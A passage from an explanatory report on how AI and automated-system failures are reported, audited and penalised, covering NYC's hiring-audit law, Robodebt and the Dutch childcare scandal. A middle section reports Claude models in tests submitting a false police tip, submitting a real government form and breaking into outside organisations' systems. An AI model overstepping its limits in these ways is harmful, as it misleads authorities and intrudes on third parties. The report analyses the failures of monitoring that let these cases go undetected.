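| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | 15 days | 10 days or 2 days | Mostly not |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days | 24 hours | Only a few kinds |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer | 30 days | 5 working days | Yes, for dangerous malfunctions |
| EU aviation | Staff, then their employer | 72 hours each | None | Yes |

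Aviation also makes it safer to report mistakes. EU law limits when employers and authorities can punish people for honest mistakes they report, although gross negligence is still punishable. In the United States, pilots can send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to fine them. SB 53 provides some similar protection by barring retaliation against certain employees who report serious risks and requiring the largest developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But it covers employees who report their company, while pilots often report their own mistakes. AI companies need both kinds of report, because the engineer who set up a test badly is usually the first to know about it.

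### How much goes unreported

Even long-established reporting systems miss most incidents. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report device-related deaths and serious injuries. The 1% figure is too old to apply to AI, but it is a reason not to assume that few reports mean few problems.

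There is no comparable figure for AI because nobody knows how many incidents there are. Rao and colleagues found disagreement about what counts as an "AI incident", and each public database uses its own criteria. Workshop participants said that collections of incidents depend heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic events over routine errors, such as a thousand incorrect letters. They also pointed out that companies have little incentive to report. A company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and will look worse if it publishes them.

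Ordinary users also report few incidents, especially if the form is long or they don't know it exists. Some can't know that anything went wrong. A claimant who is refused, for example, sees only their own decision and may assume the rules were against them.

The benefits agency can at least measure its own under-reporting. Based on its lawyers' random sample, an estimated 2,000 refusals a year were wrong before the update. Reviews requested by applicants correct 300 of these, so a director who relied on successful complaints would miss about 85% of the mistakes. AI companies could make the same comparison by having people read a random sample of their systems' activity in full and check how many of the problems they find had already been reported.

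### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One of the pages was on the police department's site for unsolved murders.

Claude filled in a tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect. Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but says its view may change.

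The instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. As The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports, they did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had overlooked that a model could also do damage that way.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about it until then. They searched the site's records and found it among the spam, so it had never reached an investigator. The department said a person would have vetted the tip in any case, but called the delay "unacceptable". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* adds that Anthropic had ended the test that produced the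 tip and introduced an extra validation step for future ones.

The police were notified 81 days after the tip, though they described the delay as two months. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. Nine days would have been well within SB 53's 15-day limit, though the law almost certainly didn't cover this incident. A stricter deadline could have saved nine days at most, because such deadlines start on discovery. That may even make a company slightly less eager to look.

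Anthropic already had a transcript of what Claude did, but it had no check to pick that transcript out from the rest. A daily list of every form its models had submitted to an outside website might have been enough. But if a company designs its alarms around the actions it has forbidden, they will miss any harmful action it didn't think to forbid.

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for the report but missed some that it should have included. The missed transcripts included a fourth break-in, from January, as Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

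Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out those with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the resulting 9.2 million. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. This is a sensible way to cope with a shortage of human checkers, but it misses anything that the software filters out or Claude fails to recognise. The company published the result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip. A search for unexpected internet access may not have helped much to find the tip, because the test that produced it was supposed to use live web pages.

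The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which it published two days after contacting the police. In another, a model submitted a real government form after a practice copy failed to load. The company considers the practical impact of all these cases minimal. It has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built new safeguards, which blocked all the reported cases in its tests. This testing was necessary but easy, because the designers knew what they had to block. It would be harder and more informative if people who didn't build the safeguards wrote new kinds of forbidden action to plant in the transcripts.

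Anthropic found the tip itself, told the police and published the case, which brought it critical headlines around the world. A company that never looked would have had no such headlines, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic monitors its models worse than its competitors do. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they haven't detected or disclosed. The police couldn't have uncovered the Anthropic incident alone, since all they had was an anonymous message in a spam folder.

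The January break-in came to light in August, when Anthropic found the missing transcripts while gathering files to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Preparing those files exposed a gap in the company's own search before METR had examined anything.

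## Auditing a system after deployment

An outside auditor asks for records that an organisation may never have compiled for itself, as happened when Anthropic gathered its files for METR. The main argument for auditing is that the auditor can then compare thousands of decisions and find faults that hardly show in any single case.

Suppose 2,000 of the benefits agency's 100,000 applicants have two part-time jobs, and the system refuses 700 of them, 200 wrongly. If three caseworkers share the year's 30,000 refusals, each reads 40 a day and sees one of these mistakes about every four days, along with two or three other mistakes a day. A caseworker may suspect a pattern but can't tell how large it is. An auditor could separate the two-job refusals from the rest and have a benefits lawyer decide 100 from each group afresh. In 20 days, the lawyer would find about 29 mistakes among the two-job refusals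 and six among the others.

Outside researchers found the bias in the US health algorithm in much the same way, by comparing tens of thousands of patients whom doctors had seen one at a time. The agency's monitoring team could make the comparison too, but only if someone there thought of it and was willing to accept the result. Outsiders ask different questions and usually have less to lose from a bad result.

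### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and the agency first agree on which versions of the system, which months and which decisions the audit will cover. They also have to decide whether it includes the caseworkers. If a caseworker corrected a wrong refusal before the letter went out, an audit of the software alone would count the error, but an audit of the letters would not. An audit can't cover a system that nobody has listed. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported on a state audit that drew attention to how New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools.

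Next, the audit needs a standard for what counts as a failure. At the sign-off, the director set a limit of 3% of applications wrongly refused, which is the same as 10% of refusals. The auditor might add that no group's share of wrong refusals may be more than double the overall share. Both sides should agree on the standard before anyone sees results, or the auditor could try ten measures and report the most favourable. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of hiring software in New York City, uses the term "discrimination-hacking" for choosing data or models that make a system look fair.

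Once the auditor has access to the system or its records, testing can begin. In a random sample of 600 refusals, the lawyer would expect to find 40 wrong ones, or 6.7%, with a margin of error of two percentage points, so the system meets the 10% limit. It fails the limit for groups, because about 29% of refusals of people with two jobs are wrong. The auditor could also re-decide some of the cases that the agency's monitoring team has checked, to see whether the team's figures are reliable.

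The report should give the results against each standard, the access the auditor had, and anything the tests left out. The agency can correct factual errors in a draft, but it shouldn't be able to rewrite the conclusions.

After the audit, the software firm has to correct how the system handles two incomes, and the agency has to find the people it wrongly refused. The lawyer's sample identified only 29 of the 200, and the other 171 will never get their money if the work stops at the report. To find them, the agency has to decide the remaining 600 two-job refusals again, which takes one lawyer 60 working days.

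For the follow-up, the auditor returns on an agreed date, perhaps six months later, and takes a new sample, because retesting the old cases would show only that the firm had fixed those cases. The auditor should also check that the agency has paid the people it found.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do at the agency | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send in made-up applications and compare the answers | How many real applicants a fault affected |
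| Internal records | Decide old cases again, compare groups, and trace overrides and complaints | What inside the model caused a fault |
| The model itself | Inspect its design, test its parts separately and run any input through it | What staff did with the outputs, unless the auditor also has the records |

Auditors with "black-box" access, meaning access only to a system's inputs and outputs, can still test whether one detail of an application changes the decision. Suppose an auditor submits 200 pairs of made-up applications. In each pair, one person has a single job and the other has two, but their total income and everything else match. If the system approves the first and refuses the second in 20 pairs, and never does the reverse, the second job must have made the difference. Real records can't show this as clearly, because people with two jobs differ from other applicants in many ways.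 The test, however, doesn't show how many real people the agency wrongly refused.

An auditor with access to the model may be able to explain the fault. They might find, for example, that one component reads each payslip correctly and another counts the larger one twice. Firms often resist giving such access because they want to protect trade secrets. Gerchick and colleagues mention a compromise from earlier research, in which the auditor can run any test remotely without seeing the model's internal numbers.

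More access to the software doesn't always make up for missing records. An auditor with the complete US health algorithm but no medical records could have confirmed that it predicted costs well without discovering that it was passing over sick people.

The organisation that hires the auditor may not have the data the auditor needs. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with New York City's hiring law. They found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. The law sets no minimum level of access, and published audits rarely state what access the auditor had. The benefits agency could avoid this problem by writing an auditor's access into its contract with the software firm, because access would be much harder to get after a scandal.

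### Who hires, pays and can dismiss the auditor

An auditor whom the software firm chooses, pays and can replace next year has a reason to be lenient. Even an honest auditor may lose the contract to a more lenient one. If the agency hires the auditor instead, the firm loses that influence, but the director who approved the system may not want to hear that it was a mistake. An internal team knows the system best and can start immediately, but the director can move its members to other work.

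According to research that Groves and colleagues cite, independent outsiders tend to produce better audits than internal teams or contracted assessors. New York City's rules, which accompany the text of the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), disqualify as an independent auditor anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either. But an ordinary fee doesn't count as such an interest, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors and lets a vendor commission the audit of its own tool.

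Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that marked tools as having "passed" various standards, even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. That could mean the auditor was lenient, or that clients didn't publish their failures. Either would mislead a job applicant who saw only the passes.

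The agency could protect its auditor better at little expense. It could appoint the auditor for three years, so that one harsh report doesn't end the contract, and have the auditor send the report to the legislature as well as the director. A rule could also require the agency to publish its reasons for any early dismissal. For a whole industry, a regulator could choose the auditors and pay them from a fee on providers. Some national regulators, including ones in Australia and the Netherlands, can audit algorithms themselves.

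### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The first audit therefore helps the employer decide whether to approve the tool, and the yearly repeats examine it in use. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do.

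The auditor has to compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The comparison uses the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio just meets this threshold, but it would have been 0.78 if the tool had selected 39 women.

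The four-fifths rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to meet it. The rule also works badly for very small and very large groups. In the city's worked example of an audit, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Even if a tool had a 50% chance of selecting each person, a group of 17 would have a ratio below 0.8 about one time in six, compared with a large group selected at exactly 50%. With four such groups, the chance that at least one falls below 0.8 is about 52%. If a tool instead selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold, but the tool selects 500 fewer women than men, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

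Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a difference among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, 70 men and 30 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring differences at every possible cutoff.

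The impact ratio would also be a poor main test for the benefits agency, because it doesn't measure mistakes. The system might approve 70% of applicants in each of two groups, giving a ratio of 1, while wrongly refusing 1% of one group and 4% of the other. Somebody has to decide cases again from scratch to discover that difference.

### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job applicant would, about five months after enforcement began. Of the 391 employers the students checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice telling applicants that they used such a tool.

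Outsiders could not know whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. If the students found no audit, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might not have heard of the law. It might still have been looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit on a page that the students missed. It might also have had an audit done and decided not to publish the results. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Because outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law, they can count only the employers that comply.

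Null compliance also makes the published results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study were above 0.8. But an employer with a low ratio has a good reason not to publish it, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination case. Suppose 100 employers have audits, and half of the audits contain a low ratio. If 40 employers with good results publish and only 10 with bad results do, 80% of the published audits will have no low ratios.

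Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting audits up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, but could find audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 96%, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance in small groups, and none came from comparing men with women alone.

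An applicant would not learn much from many of the reports about the employer that posted them. The rules let several employers pool their data, so an audit may contain very little data from the employer that posts it. Gerchick and colleagues found what seemed to be the same results on the websites of different employers. When there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats people. The law requires the date the employer began using the tool, but 86% of the audits left it out. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year.

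### How missing data can hide a failure

Applicants don't have to give their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Several audits lacked it for more than half of applicants. The law requires auditors to report how many applicants have missing data but leaves those applicants out of the impact ratios.

The city's worked example shows how much this can matter. The tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. A note adds that the tool assessed another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far a ratio could move if all the missing people belonged to one group. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between

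*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate would be 170/640, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If the tool selected all 250 instead, the ratio would be 1.27. The published ratio of 0.84 is therefore compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

It is very unlikely that all the missing applicants belong to one group. A milder assumption is that they have the same racial mix as everyone else, so about 38 of the 250 are Black. The ratio then lies between 0.77 and 0.94, so the tool might still fall below 0.8. Among real audits that reported the number of missing applicants, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. The share actually below 0.8 could be much lower.

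Auditors could reduce the doubt without knowing anybody's race. Gerchick and colleagues suggest reporting how often the tool selected people with missing data. If it selected 120 of the 250 in the example, the possible range would narrow from 0.51–1.27 to 0.63–1.10. The city doesn't require this figure. It also forbids auditors to use software that guesses an applicant's race or sex, which avoids wrong guesses but leaves the data missing.

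### What the state comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, an elected official whom the city can't dismiss, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

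The 17 are only potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. But all 32 companies had at least published an audit, so they had made some effort to comply. The review couldn't show how many other employers should have published one but hadn't.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They add that the department had a formal procedure for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but made little use of either and hadn't checked whether employers fixed the problems it raised. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

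The department relied mostly on complaints, so the comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. In one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Test calls like these are an inexpensive way to check any complaints system, and they resemble the planted errors that the benefits agency uses on its caseworkers.

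Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller concluded that the department could but rarely did. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. Limited resources are a fair reason to set priorities, but the lack of evidence is less persuasive because most of the test complaints never reached the department, and applicants can't complain about a tool they have never heard of.

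The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, more thorough reviews of audits and a check that employers renew their audits every year. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Separately, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

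### Faults of this law and limits of any audit

Some of the failures in New York come from choices that another legislature could make differently. Others would affect a well-written law too:

| Problem in New York | What a better law could require | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Registration of every tool that scores or ranks applicants | Finding employers that don't register |
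| Audits are scattered across websites, and new ones replace old ones | A public archive that the regulator keeps | Comparing tools that employers use differently |
| Pooled or invented data reveal little about an employer | Separate results for each employer, and rules for test data | Employers with too few applicants for a reliable result |
| Missing applicants drop out of the ratios | Upper and lower limits that allow for them | People's right not to disclose their race or sex |
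| Audits cover only race and sex | Tests for age, disability and pregnancy | Groups that nobody thinks to test |
| A bad result has no consequence under this law | A duty to investigate, repair and test again | Reaching the people whom the tool has already rejected |

The last row describes the most serious fault. Local Law 144 relied on publicity to improve hiring tools, since applicants could avoid employers with biased tools and employers could demand better ones from vendors. That can't work well if employers publish few audits and people who need jobs have little choice about where to apply. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the general laws against discrimination still apply.

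A rule that banned any tool with a ratio below 0.8 would be too strict, because ratios for small groups often fall below that level by chance. An employer with a low ratio should instead have to collect more data and explain the difference. If the difference is real and the employer can't justify it, the employer should change the tool or stop using it.

Even with those repairs, an audit comes after some of the harm, too late to get last winter's rent money to a family in time. It examines the version of the system that made last year's decisions, which the provider may have since replaced. It depends on the records people chose to keep and on a standard that may leave out what matters most. An audit of hiring software alone can also miss how managers respond to the scores, or how another vendor's filter has already narrowed the pool of applicants. The benefits agency can reduce some of these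 problems by including caseworkers in the audit and repeating it after each major update.

### California's and Illinois's new audit laws

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that deal mainly with who may audit AI systems. Neither requires a company to have an audit.

According to Mondaq, AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the register to open in 2027. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or take a job where a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They also can't assign someone to an audit if that person was responsible for its subject at the client within the past 12 months.

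An audit report under AB 1405 must cover the audit's scope, its results, any limitations, measures to fix the problems found, and whether the client followed its own safety standards. These requirements would have improved many of the New York reports. But the official summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions giving the report to the client, not to the public.

Lawmakers also weakened a protection for auditors' independence. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the client afterwards may therefore have a reason to please it.

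The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the "independent verification organization". The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state will designate organisations that show expertise in assessing AI risks, but it has yet to write the criteria, which Mondaq reports are due by 1 May 2027.

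The legislature reduced the protection that an audit would give a company in court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave civil immunity for harm from an AI system if an approved private body had certified it. Another early version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim. This is an improvement because a court can now consider how thorough the audit was, whereas immunity would have made a lenient certificate as valuable as a strict one.

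The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the hiring software company Workday, opposed SB 813 in August. It argued that the bill set few minimum qualifications, such as experience or recognised accreditation, for the new organisations. It also feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice, since a company without one might look careless in court. The first objection is a good one, but the state can still address it in the criteria. The second is a real pressure on companies, but a court may reasonably want to know why a company never had a risky system checked. The alliance would prefer risk management programmes and impact assessments, which are useful but don't provide an outsider's view, because companies can carry them out themselves.

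Illinois will require some companies to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to an article on the rules for frontier AI by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Several bills in Congress would also require independent audits, but none has become law.

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the rules and its own policies required. If a developer's safety policy requires a test for dangerous abilities before each release, the auditor can look up when the test took place, what the results were and who approved the release. But if the policy requires only an easy test, the developer can pass the audit with a dangerous model. Illinois could reduce that risk by having auditors also report whether the tests were hard enough to detect the dangers they were meant to detect.

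## Penalties, recalls and compensation after harm

An auditor who finds that a benefits agency wrongly refused 200 claims cannot make the agency pay anyone. Only a court or an authority with legal powers can do that, and most of those powers prevent further harm without repairing harm already done.

### What an authority can order

| Power | Example at the benefits agency | Does it repair past harm? | Does it prevent more? |
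|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | A regulator demands the refusal records and questions the director | No, but it can identify the people harmed | Only if action follows |
| Fine | The software firm pays money to the state | No | Yes, if the fine is large enough |
| Recall, restriction or halt | The firm has to correct the system, or the agency has to stop using it | No | Yes |
| Deletion of the model | The firm destroys the model and the data it came from | No | Yes, and the firm loses what it gained |
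| Compensation | Wrongly refused applicants get the missed payments and damages | Yes, as far as money can | To some extent, because it is a cost |

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images it had collected, along with any models built from them. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to pick out people it suspected of theft. According to the FTC, the software produced thousands of false matches, and staff who received an alert followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. The company had not tested the software's accuracy before using it. The order included no fine and no compensation for customers, including those whom staff had wrongly searched.

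The FTC's newer inquiry into AI companies is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* connects the demands to a series of incidents in which the companies' models got into outside systems or tried to. By 26 October the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies it did not name, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. These demands are for gathering evidence and are not findings that anyone broke the law.

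The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of that kind, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. Consumer law may also be poorly suited to these cases, because the organisations whose systems the models broke into were not necessarily customers of either company. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents in a cybersecurity test should be liable for the harm if the agents hack somebody. Such liability would help the victims more directly than a consumer case.

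### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a fault in the software firm's system costs five families $2,000 each, and there is a 5% chance that a regulator finds out. A fine equal to the $10,000 of harm would cost the firm only $500 on average. To make the average cost equal the harm, the regulator needs

fine = harm / chance of being caught

which here is $10,000/0.05, or $200,000. With a fine of that size, it is worth the firm's while to spend up to $10,000 on preventing the fault, just as if the loss were its own. A smaller fine can be enough when prevention is cheap. If a $1,000 test would have revealed the fault, any fine above $20,000 makes the test worth buying.

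Compensation alone is a weak deterrent because firms are not always caught. If a firm that would owe families $10,000 has a 5% chance of being caught, it expects to pay only $500. To raise the expected payment to $10,000, the regulator would have to add a fine of $190,000 to the compensation.

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day that an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a full year could cost up to $546,500, not counting further violations for failing to notify candidates. But the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in a set of audits where the city's department had found one. If the department catches one violation in 17, or about 6%, a year of illegal use costs an employer about $32,000 on average, even if the city always imposes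 the maximum.

Under the formula, that penalty deters fully only if the tool does less than $32,000 of harm a year. One applicant who wrongly loses a full-time job could lose more than that. For a single first violation, the average cost is about $30. The 6% figure is only a rough guide, and an employer that publishes no audit may be harder to catch.

Lawmakers can't solve this just by raising fines. A small firm with $50,000 can't pay a $200,000 fine, and with a 5% chance of being caught it risks only $2,500 on average, however large the fine. If random audits and duties to report incidents raised that chance to 20%, the fine needed for the same deterrent would fall to $50,000, which the firm could just afford. Very large fines can also discourage a company from looking for its own faults. A regulator can reduce that problem by setting much lower fines for faults that the company reports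 promptly.

Fines work worst against public agencies because taxpayers fund them, and the director who approved a bad system loses nothing when the agency pays. Governments were the wrongdoers in two of the most expensive failures of automated benefits administration.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It used simple automation, with no machine learning. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, a method called income averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. The system would then treat her as overpaid and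 demand money back.

The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts through its Robodebt scheme, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and was linked to several suicides.

Government insiders knew from the scheme's inception that it was inconsistent with social security law, according to Schneider's account of the royal commission's 2023 report, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, soon after the letters began to arrive. The government kept the scheme going for almost three more years.

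People did complain, and Australia had several bodies they could turn to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the roles of government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner, and concluded that these checks "did not or could not" stop the scheme. From 2017, for example, some tribunal members set aside debts that rested only on income averaging, but these decisions were private and each applied to one person. The government could accept the loss of that debt, avoid a public appeal and keep sending letters to everyone else. Contesting a debt was also hard because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and people might need payslips from a job they had left five years earlier.

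In November 2019, lawyers filed a class action challenging the method rather than individual debts. That month, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. A year later, it agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline from The Conversation.

After the royal commission reported, the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement and obtained another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who had not registered by 6 March 2026 lost the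 right to claim. A deadline allows the payments to be finished, but it also excludes people who miss it because they have moved, fallen ill or stopped opening government letters.

Redress for Australia's Robodebt scheme is usually put at about A$2.4 billion, but A$1.76 billion of that is debts the government had no right to collect and has cancelled or refunded. Less than A$600 million compensates people for the harm they suffered. The government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, welcomed the latest payment but said the people who designed and authorised the scheme had still not had to answer for it.

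### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration has paid parents a childcare allowance since 2005. It had human reviewers throughout, and they made the harm to parents worse. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry, describes how officials decided in 2009 to reclaim a whole year's allowance from parents who had not paid their full share of the costs. They later did the same over administrative errors such as a missing signature. The state's lawyer had advised that they could judge each case on its merits and reclaim less.

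From 2013 the administration pursued fraud much harder. A self-learning risk model selected suspicious applications, which staff then checked by hand. The Dutch data protection authority later found the model discriminatory because it used applicants' nationality between at least March 2016 and October 2018. The staff had little reason to correct the model, because their department had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by cutting incorrect awards. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare provider, assuming that about 80% of them were in the wrong. The inquiry found no evidence for that figure.

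Parents whom officials labelled as suspected of malice or gross negligence could not get an affordable repayment plan. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments or risk losing their cars and homes. Officials gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later random check found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by current criteria, in some cases because nobody had properly recorded a reason.

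The earliest warnings again came from inside the state. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a clause allowing exceptions in extreme cases, but the government left it out because exceptions would slow a mass process. By August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry were describing full repayment as a very severe penalty for parents whom a childcare company had misled. That December the minister received letters from affected parents and from others writing on their behalf.

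Complaints failed partly because the tax administration handled objections slowly and without independence from whoever had made the first decision. Parents who went to court usually lost, since the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A reviewer who checks only whether a decision follows the rule will uphold harsh decisions when the rule itself is harsh. An internal adviser recommended compensation in March 2017, but managers rejected the advice. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that August, in a report on 232 families, but ministers treated the case as isolated. The state secretary changed course only in June 2019, after journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws asked about the evidence behind the case.

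The Dutch government ended the all-or-nothing rule in December 2019 and resigned in January 2021, after promising each affected family at least €30,000, as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. The resignation was a gesture of responsibility and did not itself return any money to the families.

Redress has required a large administrative system, which has made its own errors. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that 69,000 people applied. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains the government's answers to members of parliament, reports that the authorities had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025, and that victims receive about €40,400 each on average after a full assessment. By then the operation had cost about €6.9 billion, all from the general budget, including just over €1.7 billion in compensation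 under the main schemes.

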